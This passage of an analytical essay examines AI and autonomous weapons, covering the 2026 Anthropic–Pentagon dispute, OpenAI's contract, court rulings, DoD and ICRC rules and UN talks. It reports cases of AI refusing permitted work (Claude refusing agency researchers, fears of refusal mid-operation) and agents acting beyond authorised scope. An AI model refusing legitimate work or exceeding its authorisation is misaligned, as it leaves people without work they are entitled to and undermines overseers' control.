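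In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth warned that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats together treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

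Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but according to Amodei the department had not accepted.

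Hegseth argued that the armed forces should decide how to use what they buy, as long as the use is lawful. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the meeting, but objected to a supplier holding a veto over military operations. Fox News reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

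Parnell's assurance still leaves room for the weapons Anthropic was worried about. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can satisfy this by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon, which may then select and attack targets without anyone approving each attack. Since American policy allows such weapons, "all lawful uses" could include them. Anthropic's contract was stricter than the policy.

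On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal decision, on 3 March, relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions.

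If Michael's account of that meeting is right, the department had a reasonable complaint, because an army can't plan around a tool if it may have to phone the supplier during a battle. Thayer (2026) defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI should not reserve control over lawful military uses. But this is a reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to make that switch easier. It is a much weaker reason to treat the company as a potential saboteur, and Michael himself emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal decision, to say that a deal was "very close".

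Anthropic had also entered the drone contest during the negotiations, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The entry is consistent with its stated position, since a model can help direct drones while people still approve the attacks, but it shows that Anthropic was not trying to avoid weapons altogether.

### OpenAI's contract

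OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists OpenAI's red lines, one of which bars using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is less strict. It allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, and bars it from letting the system direct such weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

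The clause restricts a weapon only if law or policy requires human control over it. The department's directive requires human judgement, which, as the Congressional Research Service notes, need not mean manual control of the weapon. Read literally, the clause might therefore permit much of what OpenAI's red line rules out.

OpenAI also claims that the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies, even if they change later. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from American contract law and Supreme Court precedent that this appears to be wrong. The contract's wording gives some support to that conclusion, because the testing requirement cites the 2023 directive by date, but the clause on human control refers only to undated "Department policy". The difference matters because the White House has ordered the Pentagon to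 update that directive.

OpenAI's practical safeguards are probably stronger than the clause. It keeps its models on cloud servers, where it runs its own safety software, and it involves staff with security clearance. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which engineers call edge deployment. This is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but less clear for the drones at the bridge. While the link held, a model in a distant data centre could choose the targets and send the coordinates, and simpler software on each drone could do the rest. Stopping this use would then depend on whether OpenAI's safety software and staff detected it.

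### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because the department had relied on two different laws. It won one and lost the other.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the first designation, which was made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment. By then the government had also backed away from the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude in use. A deployed copy is static, and Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what the department asks it. The restrictions were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. To alter the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new version, which the department and the cloud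 companies would test before using.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that this does not require a bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). They also reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive and subversive acts.

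The majority's reading is very broad. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk. By the same reasoning, any company that trains a model to refuse some requests could be one, since training always affects what the model will do.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Judge Lin's ruling gives an account of that episode more favorable to Anthropic. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial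 version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Still, the fear reflects something new about these models as weapons, since a mine cannot refuse an order. If an officer ordered an attack on a crowded market, most people would want the model to refuse. But training that makes such a refusal more likely might also make the model refuse a lawful order that only resembles an unlawful one. If it did so during the night, the soldiers waiting at the bridge would find that nothing was stopping the tanks.

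The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, while Lin's injunction still blocks the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had apparently not ruled by early December. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

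Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His description is broader than that of Lin, who found that Anthropic had held out over only two uses.

### How much is known about reliability

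Amodei's claim that the models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons is credible partly because his company lost business over it. But the claim is a judgement by the people who build Claude, and his statement gives no error rate that anyone could check. He told the department in January that the restrictions came from Anthropic's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

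The parties in the California case agreed that language models can produce answers that depart from what their trainers wanted or that reflect mistaken judgements in the training data, and that the danger grows when a model acts with little or no supervision. In 2026, agents built on general-purpose models acted outside the scope that people had authorised. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so changing suppliers would not obviously solve the problem.

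Anthropic said in evidence in the same case that government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance, apart from the argument over restrictions. This praise is little help in judging Claude as part of a weapon, because a model could be excellent at summarizing intelligence reports and still fail when used in a drone strike. An analyst can correct a poor summary before anyone acts on it, but a strike can't be undone.

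The department and its cloud providers test each new version with prompts that imitate real work, and compare the answers with earlier results and with what people would do. Testing a weapon this way would take many prompts. If a model decides about one vehicle at the bridge in each of 3,000 independent, realistic trials and never attacks wrongly, testers can be about 95% confident that its true rate of wrongful attacks is below one in 1,000. If 500 vehicles approach the bridge each night, a rate just under that limit would still mean about five wrongful attacks in ten nights. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble conditions at the real bridge, which is much harder to ensure when the model can respond to almost any detail.

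### Whether generality is the break with older weapons

The argument that general-purpose models break with the past starts with the weapon review that Article 36 requires. Even a learned recogniser comes with a list of object types, and a reviewer can test it on pictures of each. A general-purpose model has no fixed target profile, because each order creates a new one. A reviewer who approves the system therefore can't know what an officer's instructions will later make it attack.

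The number of possible situations makes a model even harder to review. Suppose a reviewer lists 20 things that may or may not be true at the bridge, such as whether it is dark, refugees are crossing, or a truck is towing another. These can combine in more than a million ways. Nearly all the combinations are equivalent for a mine, which responds only to the weight on its plate, but any of the 20 might change what a model does, and so might the wording of the order. If the result is a massacre that the commander could not have foreseen, the worry about a responsibility gap applies again, and more strongly.

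A related argument is that a general-purpose model is a weapon only when someone connects it to one. A copy of Claude might draft supply requests one day and direct armed drones the next, after a programmer has added one tool without changing the model's weights. The Ottawa Treaty could ban mines based on what they were designed to do, but nobody designed Claude to attack vehicles. An inspector who examined only the model could not tell which of the two jobs it was doing.

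This second argument is less persuasive. Truck engines and radios also become parts of weapons only when someone installs them, and reviewers deal with that by examining the assembled weapon. They could also examine the model together with its tools and drones. The lack of a fixed target profile is the greater difficulty, because it remains even when reviewers examine the whole system.

A commander can confine a general-purpose model to a narrow task. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that defence officials have said they want this for the drones in the contest, with generative AI translating commands but not controlling how the drones behave. Engineers can enforce such limits with ordinary software rules placed between the model and the weapons. For an attack on a bridge, the rules might allow at most three strikes,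 all before dawn and within 200 metres of the bridge, and only after an officer has confirmed each target. The software would block any command that broke a rule, whatever the model's output. If the software worked and nobody could bypass it, a reviewer could learn the limits of the harm from the rules, without being able to predict what the model would do.

This is a good reply, and it makes the system resemble weapons that states already accept, such as Phalanx, whose crews also rely on limits set in advance. But limits on place, time and number don't establish whether a truck is carrying shells or children. Someone or something still has to judge that, and if the officer confirms targets from a poor camera image in a few seconds, the confirmation adds little.

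Translating an order also requires the model to interpret it. To turn "stop vehicles" into instructions for a drone, the model has to define "vehicle" and choose a method of stopping one. If the result is "attack anything larger than a car", the model has created the target profile. The officer can catch the mistake if the system shows her the finished instruction in plain terms and waits for her approval. Donovan wanted operators to have this kind of understanding of what the system is doing and why, but it becomes harder to maintain when one operator directs a large fleet and the orders change every few minutes.

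Strict limits also sacrifice much of a general model's value, which is its ability to handle situations nobody listed beforehand. If the enemy starts ferrying trucks across the river upstream, a system that can strike only within 200 metres of the bridge would fail to stop them. A commander who sees this will want to widen the area, and the Pentagon's January strategy, as The Decoder describes it, already aims to use AI agents broadly across the battlefield.

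A model that can only pass on approved instructions for one bridge on one night is similar enough to a homing missile that earlier automated weapons are a useful guide. They become less useful as people add tools and remove limits, because mines, ship guns and missiles never had to interpret orders. A reviewer would therefore have to approve a specific model with specific tools and limits, and review it again whenever any of these changed.

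## Where states and the Red Cross draw the line

Defence ministries cannot examine every weapon that contains a computer with equal care, so they need a way to tell which ones require special rules. The US Department of Defense (DoD), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the parties to a UN weapons convention have each tried to provide one. All three had to decide how to treat mines, ship guns and homing missiles, and they based their decisions on different features.

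### The American directive

The DoD's directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in 2023, mainly determines who must approve what. Before a military service begins formal development of an autonomous weapon, it must get approval from a small group of senior officials, including two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar group must approve the weapon again before troops receive it.

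Many weapons don't require review by these officials. Besides mines, the directive excludes unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser, and cyber weapons. It covers fire-and-forget missiles, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists among semi-autonomous weapons, but these need senior review only if they also have a mode in which they select targets themselves.

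An autonomous weapon can also skip the review if it meets three conditions. An operator must supervise it, it must attack equipment and not people, and it must be defending a crewed ship, vehicle or base against an attack too fast or too large for people to handle alone. Phalanx meets all three when it fires at missiles. The same gun would need a senior review if nobody supervised it, if it fired at people who came near a base's fence, or if an army mounted it on a truck and sent it out to find targets.

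The exemption applies regardless of how the software works. The directive has separate requirements for weapons that use AI, but a supervised gun that recognised missiles with a neural network could skip the review just like one that followed written rules. That is reasonable far out at sea, where almost nothing else looks or moves like a missile, but harder to defend near an airport, where the gun's safety would depend on how reliably the network recognised airliners.

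The conditions are also looser than they appear. Equipment can have people in it, so a speedboat carrying four people presumably still counts as equipment. The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A captain who leaves Phalanx in automatic mode accepts some risk to passing aircraft in order to protect a crew. If Phalanx is defending an uncrewed ship, the aircraft face the same risk but the gun protects only equipment, and the exemption doesn't require a stronger reason to fire.

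Senior officials can approve a weapon that needs their review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive shows which weapons American officials considered familiar enough for ordinary procedures, but it doesn't treat the others as wrong in themselves. The update that the White House has ordered may change which weapons need senior review.

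The DoD's *Law of War Manual*, its handbook for military lawyers, says mines may be regarded as "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because the victim, not the operator, sets them off. Leaving mines out of the directive therefore doesn't mean that the department sees them as a different kind of thing. Mines already have their own treaties and policies, so a second set of procedures would add little.

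The manual also argues that the law of war binds people, not weapons, so a weapon doesn't have to make legal judgements. But someone who uses a more autonomous weapon may have to take more precautions, such as monitoring it or building in a timer that switches it off. The 1996 mine protocol gives armies nearly the same choice for the anti-personnel mines they lay by hand.

This is an official version of the argument from precedent. It correctly describes who must obey the law, but it is weaker as a moral argument, because a lawyer from a country in the Ottawa Treaty, such as France or Canada, could cite only mines meant for vehicles or ships as precedent.

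### What the Red Cross would ban

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states to adopt new binding rules that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. States would allow other autonomous weapons but limit their targets, duration of use, area of operation and number of strikes, and require human supervision. Diplomats call this a two-tier approach. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) writes that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

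The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes exact wording for the ban on targeting people. States could not develop or use lethal autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The phrase comes almost unchanged from the Ottawa Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, but the ICRC's rule would also apply to weapons such as sentry guns and diving drones. It would cover weapons "designed or used" in this way, whereas the Ottawa definition considers only design. A crew that set an anti-tank drone to hunt infantry would therefore break the rule.

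The ICRC adds weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person. This closes a possible gap for learned systems, since a manufacturer might claim that its drone responds to a pattern of pixels rather than a person's presence. The Ukrainian recogniser ZIR, for example, has a category for infantry. Under the ICRC's wording, a pilot could still use ZIR to follow a soldier the pilot had picked out, but nobody could let it find and attack soldiers by itself.

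The ICRC's reasons differ from those that won support for the mine ban. It struggles to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers, as well as civilians. A soldier may be a lawful target until he drops his rifle and raises his hands, but attacking him after that is unlawful even if the weapon correctly recognised his uniform. The ICRC also expects police forces to want these weapons, although human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It warns that armed groups and criminals might get hold of the weapons too.

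Adding a timer does not resolve these objections, and neither does software that can tell a soldier from a farmer. Their weakness is that they rest partly on a prediction about what machines will be able to recognise. An opponent could add that a gunner who fires artillery at a trench 20 kilometres away cannot see anyone surrendering there either. The comparison is partly fair, but the gunner decides on each attack with recent information about that trench. If a drone hunts for soldiers all night over a wide area, their situation may change several times between the commander's decision and the moment the drone finds them.

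The same concern about change explains the ICRC's other proposal, which would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars. These are very unlikely to become civilian between the moment someone activates a weapon and the moment it attacks. The proposal would exclude ordinary objects that are lawful targets only because of their location or how an army uses or plans to use them. If an army borrows a civilian bus, for example, the bus may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time of the strike.

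The ICRC lists missiles among objects that are military by nature, so the rule would not prohibit Phalanx's main job of shooting them down. Ship defence has the advantage that its targets are almost certainly lawful, and the ICRC in effect extends this reasoning to warships and tanks. This is a larger step than it may seem, because a missile has nobody on board, while a tank's crew may be trying to surrender and the tank may be next to a school. The ICRC claims only that the risk is "significantly lower" than with other objects, so it also wants limits on area and duration.

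Under the ICRC's rule, armed forces would lose the ability to send autonomous weapons to search for some lawful targets. The container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* was a lawful target in 1982 but not a military object by nature. An Argentine pilot who had identified her could still have attacked her under the rule, but nobody could have sent out a weapon to search for ships of her kind. The rule would also restrict drones that hunt supply lorries. Many armies move fuel and shells in ordinary commercial lorries, which the drones could attack only if a person picked them out.

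The rule would also be awkward to apply to mines. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, but an ordinary anti-vehicle mine could hardly satisfy a restriction to objects that are military by nature, even though the Ottawa Treaty allows such mines. Negotiators could avoid the conflict by leaving mines to the treaties that already govern them, as the American directive does. But drones that can distinguish a tank from a tractor would then face a stricter rule than ordinary mines, which can't.

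### From the December draft to the September text

The ICRC wrote its working paper for talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also includes the mine protocols of 1980 and 1996. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired a group of government experts that met there for 30 days over three years. The group's task was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a binding treaty. All 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result.

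The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets. The draft left open the possibility of excluding "certain types of systems" later, but didn't name any.

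Much of the draft restated existing law, but one paragraph listed measures states should take to keep these weapons under human control. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should be able to deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" equip them to destroy or disable themselves. They should also confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC cites this last clause as an earlier version of the restriction it wants.

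These measures closely resemble the old rules for mines, which also restricted place and time but not the choice of victim. The draft was looser, though. It had no numbers, while the mine protocol limits how many mines may still work after 120 days. Its "and/or" also meant that a drone with a radio-controlled off switch and no timer would have complied, even though an enemy could jam the switch.

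The draft had one measure with no equivalent in the mine rules: states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This is better targeted than a ban on every weapon that alters its internal state, because it would still allow Phalanx. It is less helpful with a general-purpose model. Such a model may treat a bicycle as a vehicle in one camera image and not in the next, even though its weights stay fixed, and it is unclear whether that would count as changing the mission or only as carrying it out.

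The experts adopted their final text late on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the agreement a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical divisions. The group's report, as quoted by Lundgren and Wood, describes the weapons as those "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", without intervention by a human operator, "in a way that results in loss of life". The main sentence of the December draft did not mention loss of life.

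Lundgren and Wood consider this far too broad. It counts a system built only to shoot down missiles as a lethal autonomous weapon, because the wreckage can kill people if it falls on a town. Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record that the breadth was deliberate. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design purpose or primary function. Phalanx is therefore included, although it exists to defend ships. The breadth matters less than Lundgren and Wood suggest, because the text doesn't ban everything it includes, and a navy that uses Phalanx carefully would have little to change.

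The more important dispute concerned homing missiles. A second sentence in the same paragraph excludes weapons that attack a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have determined. This closely follows the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. As an example of such a group, In den Bosch gave a particular formation that the attackers have identified. He said the text still covers a weapon if the attackers specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. The text therefore excludes a Harpoon fired at a chosen frigate but covers a Harpy sent to look for any radar of a certain type.

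Several delegations thought the exclusion created a loophole. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland argued that the operator's assessment of a target "degrades over time", and degrades more the longer and farther the weapon operates. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama and New Zealand supported this. Bangladesh preferred the wording "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine each target, not just the group. Under that wording, a crew that released 40 skeets over a column of tanks might have had to pick out each tank first.

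Ireland's objection is convincing, because the homing missiles hit the wrong ship after the launching crew's information had become incomplete or out of date. The understanding that In den Bosch recorded kept the phrase "specific group of targets" and set no limit on how long before the strike the attackers may choose those targets. The case of the scattered tank formation is therefore as unclear under this understanding as it is under the American directive.

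Applied to some familiar weapons, the three approaches would probably give these results:

| Weapon | DoD directive | ICRC proposals | UN characterisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Not covered | Banned, if the new rules cover mines | Arguable |
| Phalanx firing at a missile | No senior review | Allowed within limits | Included |
| Harpoon fired at a chosen warship | No senior review | Outside the new rules | Excluded |
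| Harpy searching for military radars | Senior review | Allowed within limits | Included |
| Drone searching for soldiers | Senior review | Banned | Included |

### What the final text lost

To get everyone's consent, negotiators changed widely supported provisions at the insistence of Russia, the United States and some other states, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final text dropped a reference to ethical considerations and narrowed the relevant law from international law as a whole to the law of war. It also dropped references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

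The loss of those last four words matters most for learned systems. Under the July draft, as the ICRC describes it, states would have had to ensure that a weapon's way of identifying and selecting targets was adequately predictable and reliable. A pressure mine is clearly predictable, but a neural network might mistake a tractor for artillery, and this duty would have given reviewers a reason to demand more testing. Existing law still forbids indiscriminate attacks, and the adopted text affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, but neither specifies how well a government must understand a target-recognition system before using it.

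The group also removed a paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In den Bosch explained on 3 September that he deleted it because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have (United Nations transcript). The Ottawa Treaty gets much of its strength from provisions of this kind, because an inspector can find a stockpile long before anyone uses it.

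In den Bosch presented the result at a preparatory meeting the following week. He said that the text specifies how people are to exercise control and judgement and includes measures for doing so, but he did not list limits on area, duration or self-deactivation. A provision on mission parameters was still under discussion on the last evening. Türkiye stated for the record that the provision did not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Under that reading, if an officer may authorise parameters as loose as "stop vehicles from crossing the bridge", a general-purpose model could stay within them and still select which vehicles to destroy.

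Türkiye added that the text created no new obligations and that its references to human control set no standard beyond existing law. Other governments may disagree, but a consensus that includes that statement is weak evidence that states have accepted a new rule. It does show that they could roughly agree on what they were talking about, after failing to do so for a decade.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

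The parties met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, but the conference did not agree, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. The conference instead gave the experts a new two-year mandate. They are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to A News.

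The conference president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). A mandate to negotiate would have made a treaty the purpose of the talks. Under this one, any party can spend two years discussing the content and then refuse to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

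The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the case Russia had made at the preparatory meeting. Russia holds that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that there is no convincing argument for additional restrictions in advance, and that these weapons can greatly reduce the harm the law of war tries to prevent. It accepts that humans must control them but wants each state to decide how.

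Treaty supporters and Russia agree that existing law applies, but disagree about whether it is specific enough. The weapons reviewed so far suggest that it often isn't. For example, it doesn't set how long a weapon may search or how much testing a recogniser needs. Russia's point about reducing harm is a fair objection to a ban on all autonomous weapons, which some campaigners once wanted. It has much less force against the ICRC's proposals, because a weapon with unpredictable effects is unlikely to protect civilians, and the proposals would leave many of the more accurate weapons lawful.

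The United States has long preferred non-binding rules. At the previous Review Conference in 2021, its delegation argued that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that the US proposal for a code of conduct received little support. In 2026 the United States again opposed binding rules, as did Russia and Israel, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press.

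Governments could agree on a code of conduct sooner than a treaty and revise it as the technology changed, and the United States has already imposed procedures on itself through a DoD directive. But a government can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. American policy on anti-personnel mines changed with the administration, while the states that left the Ottawa Treaty had to give six months' notice and explain why.

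Austria told the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would not resolve what the experts had left open, and that without a treaty each country would interpret the law in its own way. Bangladesh had argued less idealistically in the September session that states limit weapons when doing so improves their own security, and that delay could let technology overtake what they had already agreed. Bangladesh seems right about timing. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them, and drones that search for targets will be much harder to restrict once a country's defence relies on thousands of them.

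Support for binding rules has grown. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries calling for new law in 2021 and 76 backing negotiations by September 2026. Of those 76, 70 belong to the convention, a majority of its parties. In October, 163 states supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to the ICRC. Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules at the November conference. These counts measure support for slightly different things, and a government that votes for a general call may still object to a particular ban.

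None of these majorities can overcome a single objection in Geneva. In 2021, Human Rights Watch suggested negotiating a separate treaty, as supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had done. Russia maintains that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. A separate treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined it, but its supporters would not need either country's consent to include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

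## Which feature, if any, changes the moral category

A new treaty against autonomous weapons that target people would single out one feature of a weapon, as the Ottawa Treaty did. Diplomats may choose a feature because it is easy to define or because enough governments will accept it, whether or not it makes a weapon wrong in itself. The older cases are good evidence of which differences people have cared about. The table compares these cases with two kinds of AI weapon, and its last row is still hypothetical.

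| Weapon | Does a person decide at the moment of attack? | Intended target | How long is it dangerous? | What can it tell apart? | Can someone watch and stop it? | Target profile | Tasks | How states treat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | No | People | Often years | Almost nothing | Rarely | Specified | One | Most have banned it |
| Command-detonated charge | Yes | People or vehicles | While a soldier is ready | Whatever the soldier can see | Yes | None, the soldier decides | One | Allowed |
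| Anti-vehicle mine | No | Vehicles | Often years | Heavy from light | Rarely | Specified | One | Allowed, with rules |
| Moored contact mine | No | Ships | Months or years | Almost nothing | Rarely | Specified | One | Allowed, with rules |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | No | Mostly missiles | While switched on | Fast, approaching objects from others | Yes, briefly | Specified | One | Allowed |
| Anti-ship missile | Only at launch | Ships | Minutes | Radar echoes by size or position | Usually not | Specified | One | Allowed |
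| SMArt 155 shell | Only at firing | Armoured vehicles | Under a minute | Vehicles from ground | No | Specified | One | Exempt from the cluster munitions ban |
| Harpy | No | Radars | Hours | One radar signal from another | Not required | Specified | One | Allowed |
| Drone that searches with a learned recogniser | No | Vehicles, sometimes people | Minutes or hours | Kinds of object | Sometimes | Learned | One | Unsettled |
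| General-purpose model directing armed drones | Only if someone requires it | Whatever the order covers | As long as the order lasts | Varies with the situation | Optional | New for each order | Many | Unsettled |

### Testing the features one at a time

The lack of a human decision at the moment of attack can't be enough to make a weapon unacceptable, since states have kept anti-vehicle mines, contact mines and Phalanx. A human decision doesn't make an attack acceptable either, as the shooting down of Iran Air 655 showed. The decision does matter in one close comparison, because the Ottawa Treaty bans a buried charge set off by a tripwire but not the same charge set off by a soldier.

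The intended target explains more. The anti-personnel mine is the only older weapon in the table that is meant for people and needs no human decision, and it is the only one that most states have banned. But anti-personnel mines had both features for decades before opinion turned against them, so the combination can't by itself explain the change.

Sentry guns don't settle the question either. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) describes the SGR-A1, a stationary armed robot that monitors the Korean demilitarized zone. It allegedly has a fully autonomous setting, but South Korea maintains that it uses the robot only with a human operator. The government may have expected people to object to the autonomous setting. That would suggest something about public opinion of autonomy, but no treaty bans the gun.

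Neither how long a mine lasts nor whether it can tell soldiers from civilians explains the mine ban. The ban covers mines that expire within days and would cover one that recognised soldiers, but it does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Human supervision helps to explain why campaigners tolerate Phalanx, but few people objected to the homing torpedoes of 1943, which nobody could call back.

No treaty verdict has depended on whether a target profile was specified or learned, because engineers specified the profile of every older weapon in the table. A precedent outside the table comes from the Second World War, when, as Crootof recounts, Russian trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers practised with Russian tanks, which ran on diesel rather than petrol like the German ones. On the battlefield the dogs ran to the Russian tanks because those smelled familiar. An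 engineer who trains a drone on the wrong pictures makes much the same mistake. People stopped using the dogs largely because they were inefficient, so the case is weak evidence on whether a learned profile is a moral problem.

The ability to do many kinds of task also has no precedent among these weapons, each of which does one job. The closest comparison is a soldier, who can carry out many kinds of order, and the law regulates soldiers quite differently from weapons.

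Most of the older verdicts fit a looser pattern. States accepted a weapon if its users could know roughly what it would strike and could limit where and for how long it was dangerous. This explains the rules on drifting mines, the tolerance of Phalanx and the exemption for SMArt 155. It doesn't explain why the Ottawa Treaty bans even an anti-personnel mine with a reliable timer, placed inside a fence that soldiers watch, since such a mine meets those conditions fairly well.

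### The argument from precedent

Someone who defends AI weapons by pointing to older ones can set out the argument in four steps:

1. Some weapons that armed forces have used for decades strike targets that no person picked out at the moment of attack.
2. At least some of these weapons are morally acceptable when people use them carefully.
3. AI weapons do not differ from the acceptable ones in any way that matters morally.
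4. AI weapons are therefore also acceptable when people use them carefully.

Lundgren and Wood support the first premise with 2023 work by Kevin Jon Heller and by Wood himself. Their examples of old weapons that count as autonomous are anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines. Crootof calls landmines automated rather than autonomous, because they respond predictably to a preset trigger and so do not "select" anything. But she counts Harpy as autonomous, and also Aegis when it works with Phalanx in a mode that assumes the crew is incapacitated. The first premise therefore holds even under her narrower definition of "autonomous".

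Classifying a weapon as autonomous doesn't show that it is acceptable, and Lundgren and Wood explicitly decline to judge which systems are permissible. The second premise needs its own support. State practice provides some, but governments also tolerate weapons because they are useful or because they can't agree on a ban, as the delegates at The Hague admitted about contact mines.

For the third premise, Eason's Duke University master's thesis, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), places all weapons on a continuum of autonomy. Wind can blow a crossbow arrow off course, and machine-gun bullets land around the aiming point, perhaps within 8 inches of it at 100 yards and 10 feet at 800. Eason treats this deviation as a simple kind of autonomy and argues that critics must identify the point on the continuum where more autonomy makes a weapon different in kind.

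The crossbow is a poor example of autonomy. Wind changes where an arrow lands, but the arrow does not compare the people in front of it with a target profile. If every unpredictable effect counts as autonomy, the word no longer describes what the critics object to. Eason's demand for a break point is fairer, and anyone who thinks AI weapons belong to a new category should try to identify one.

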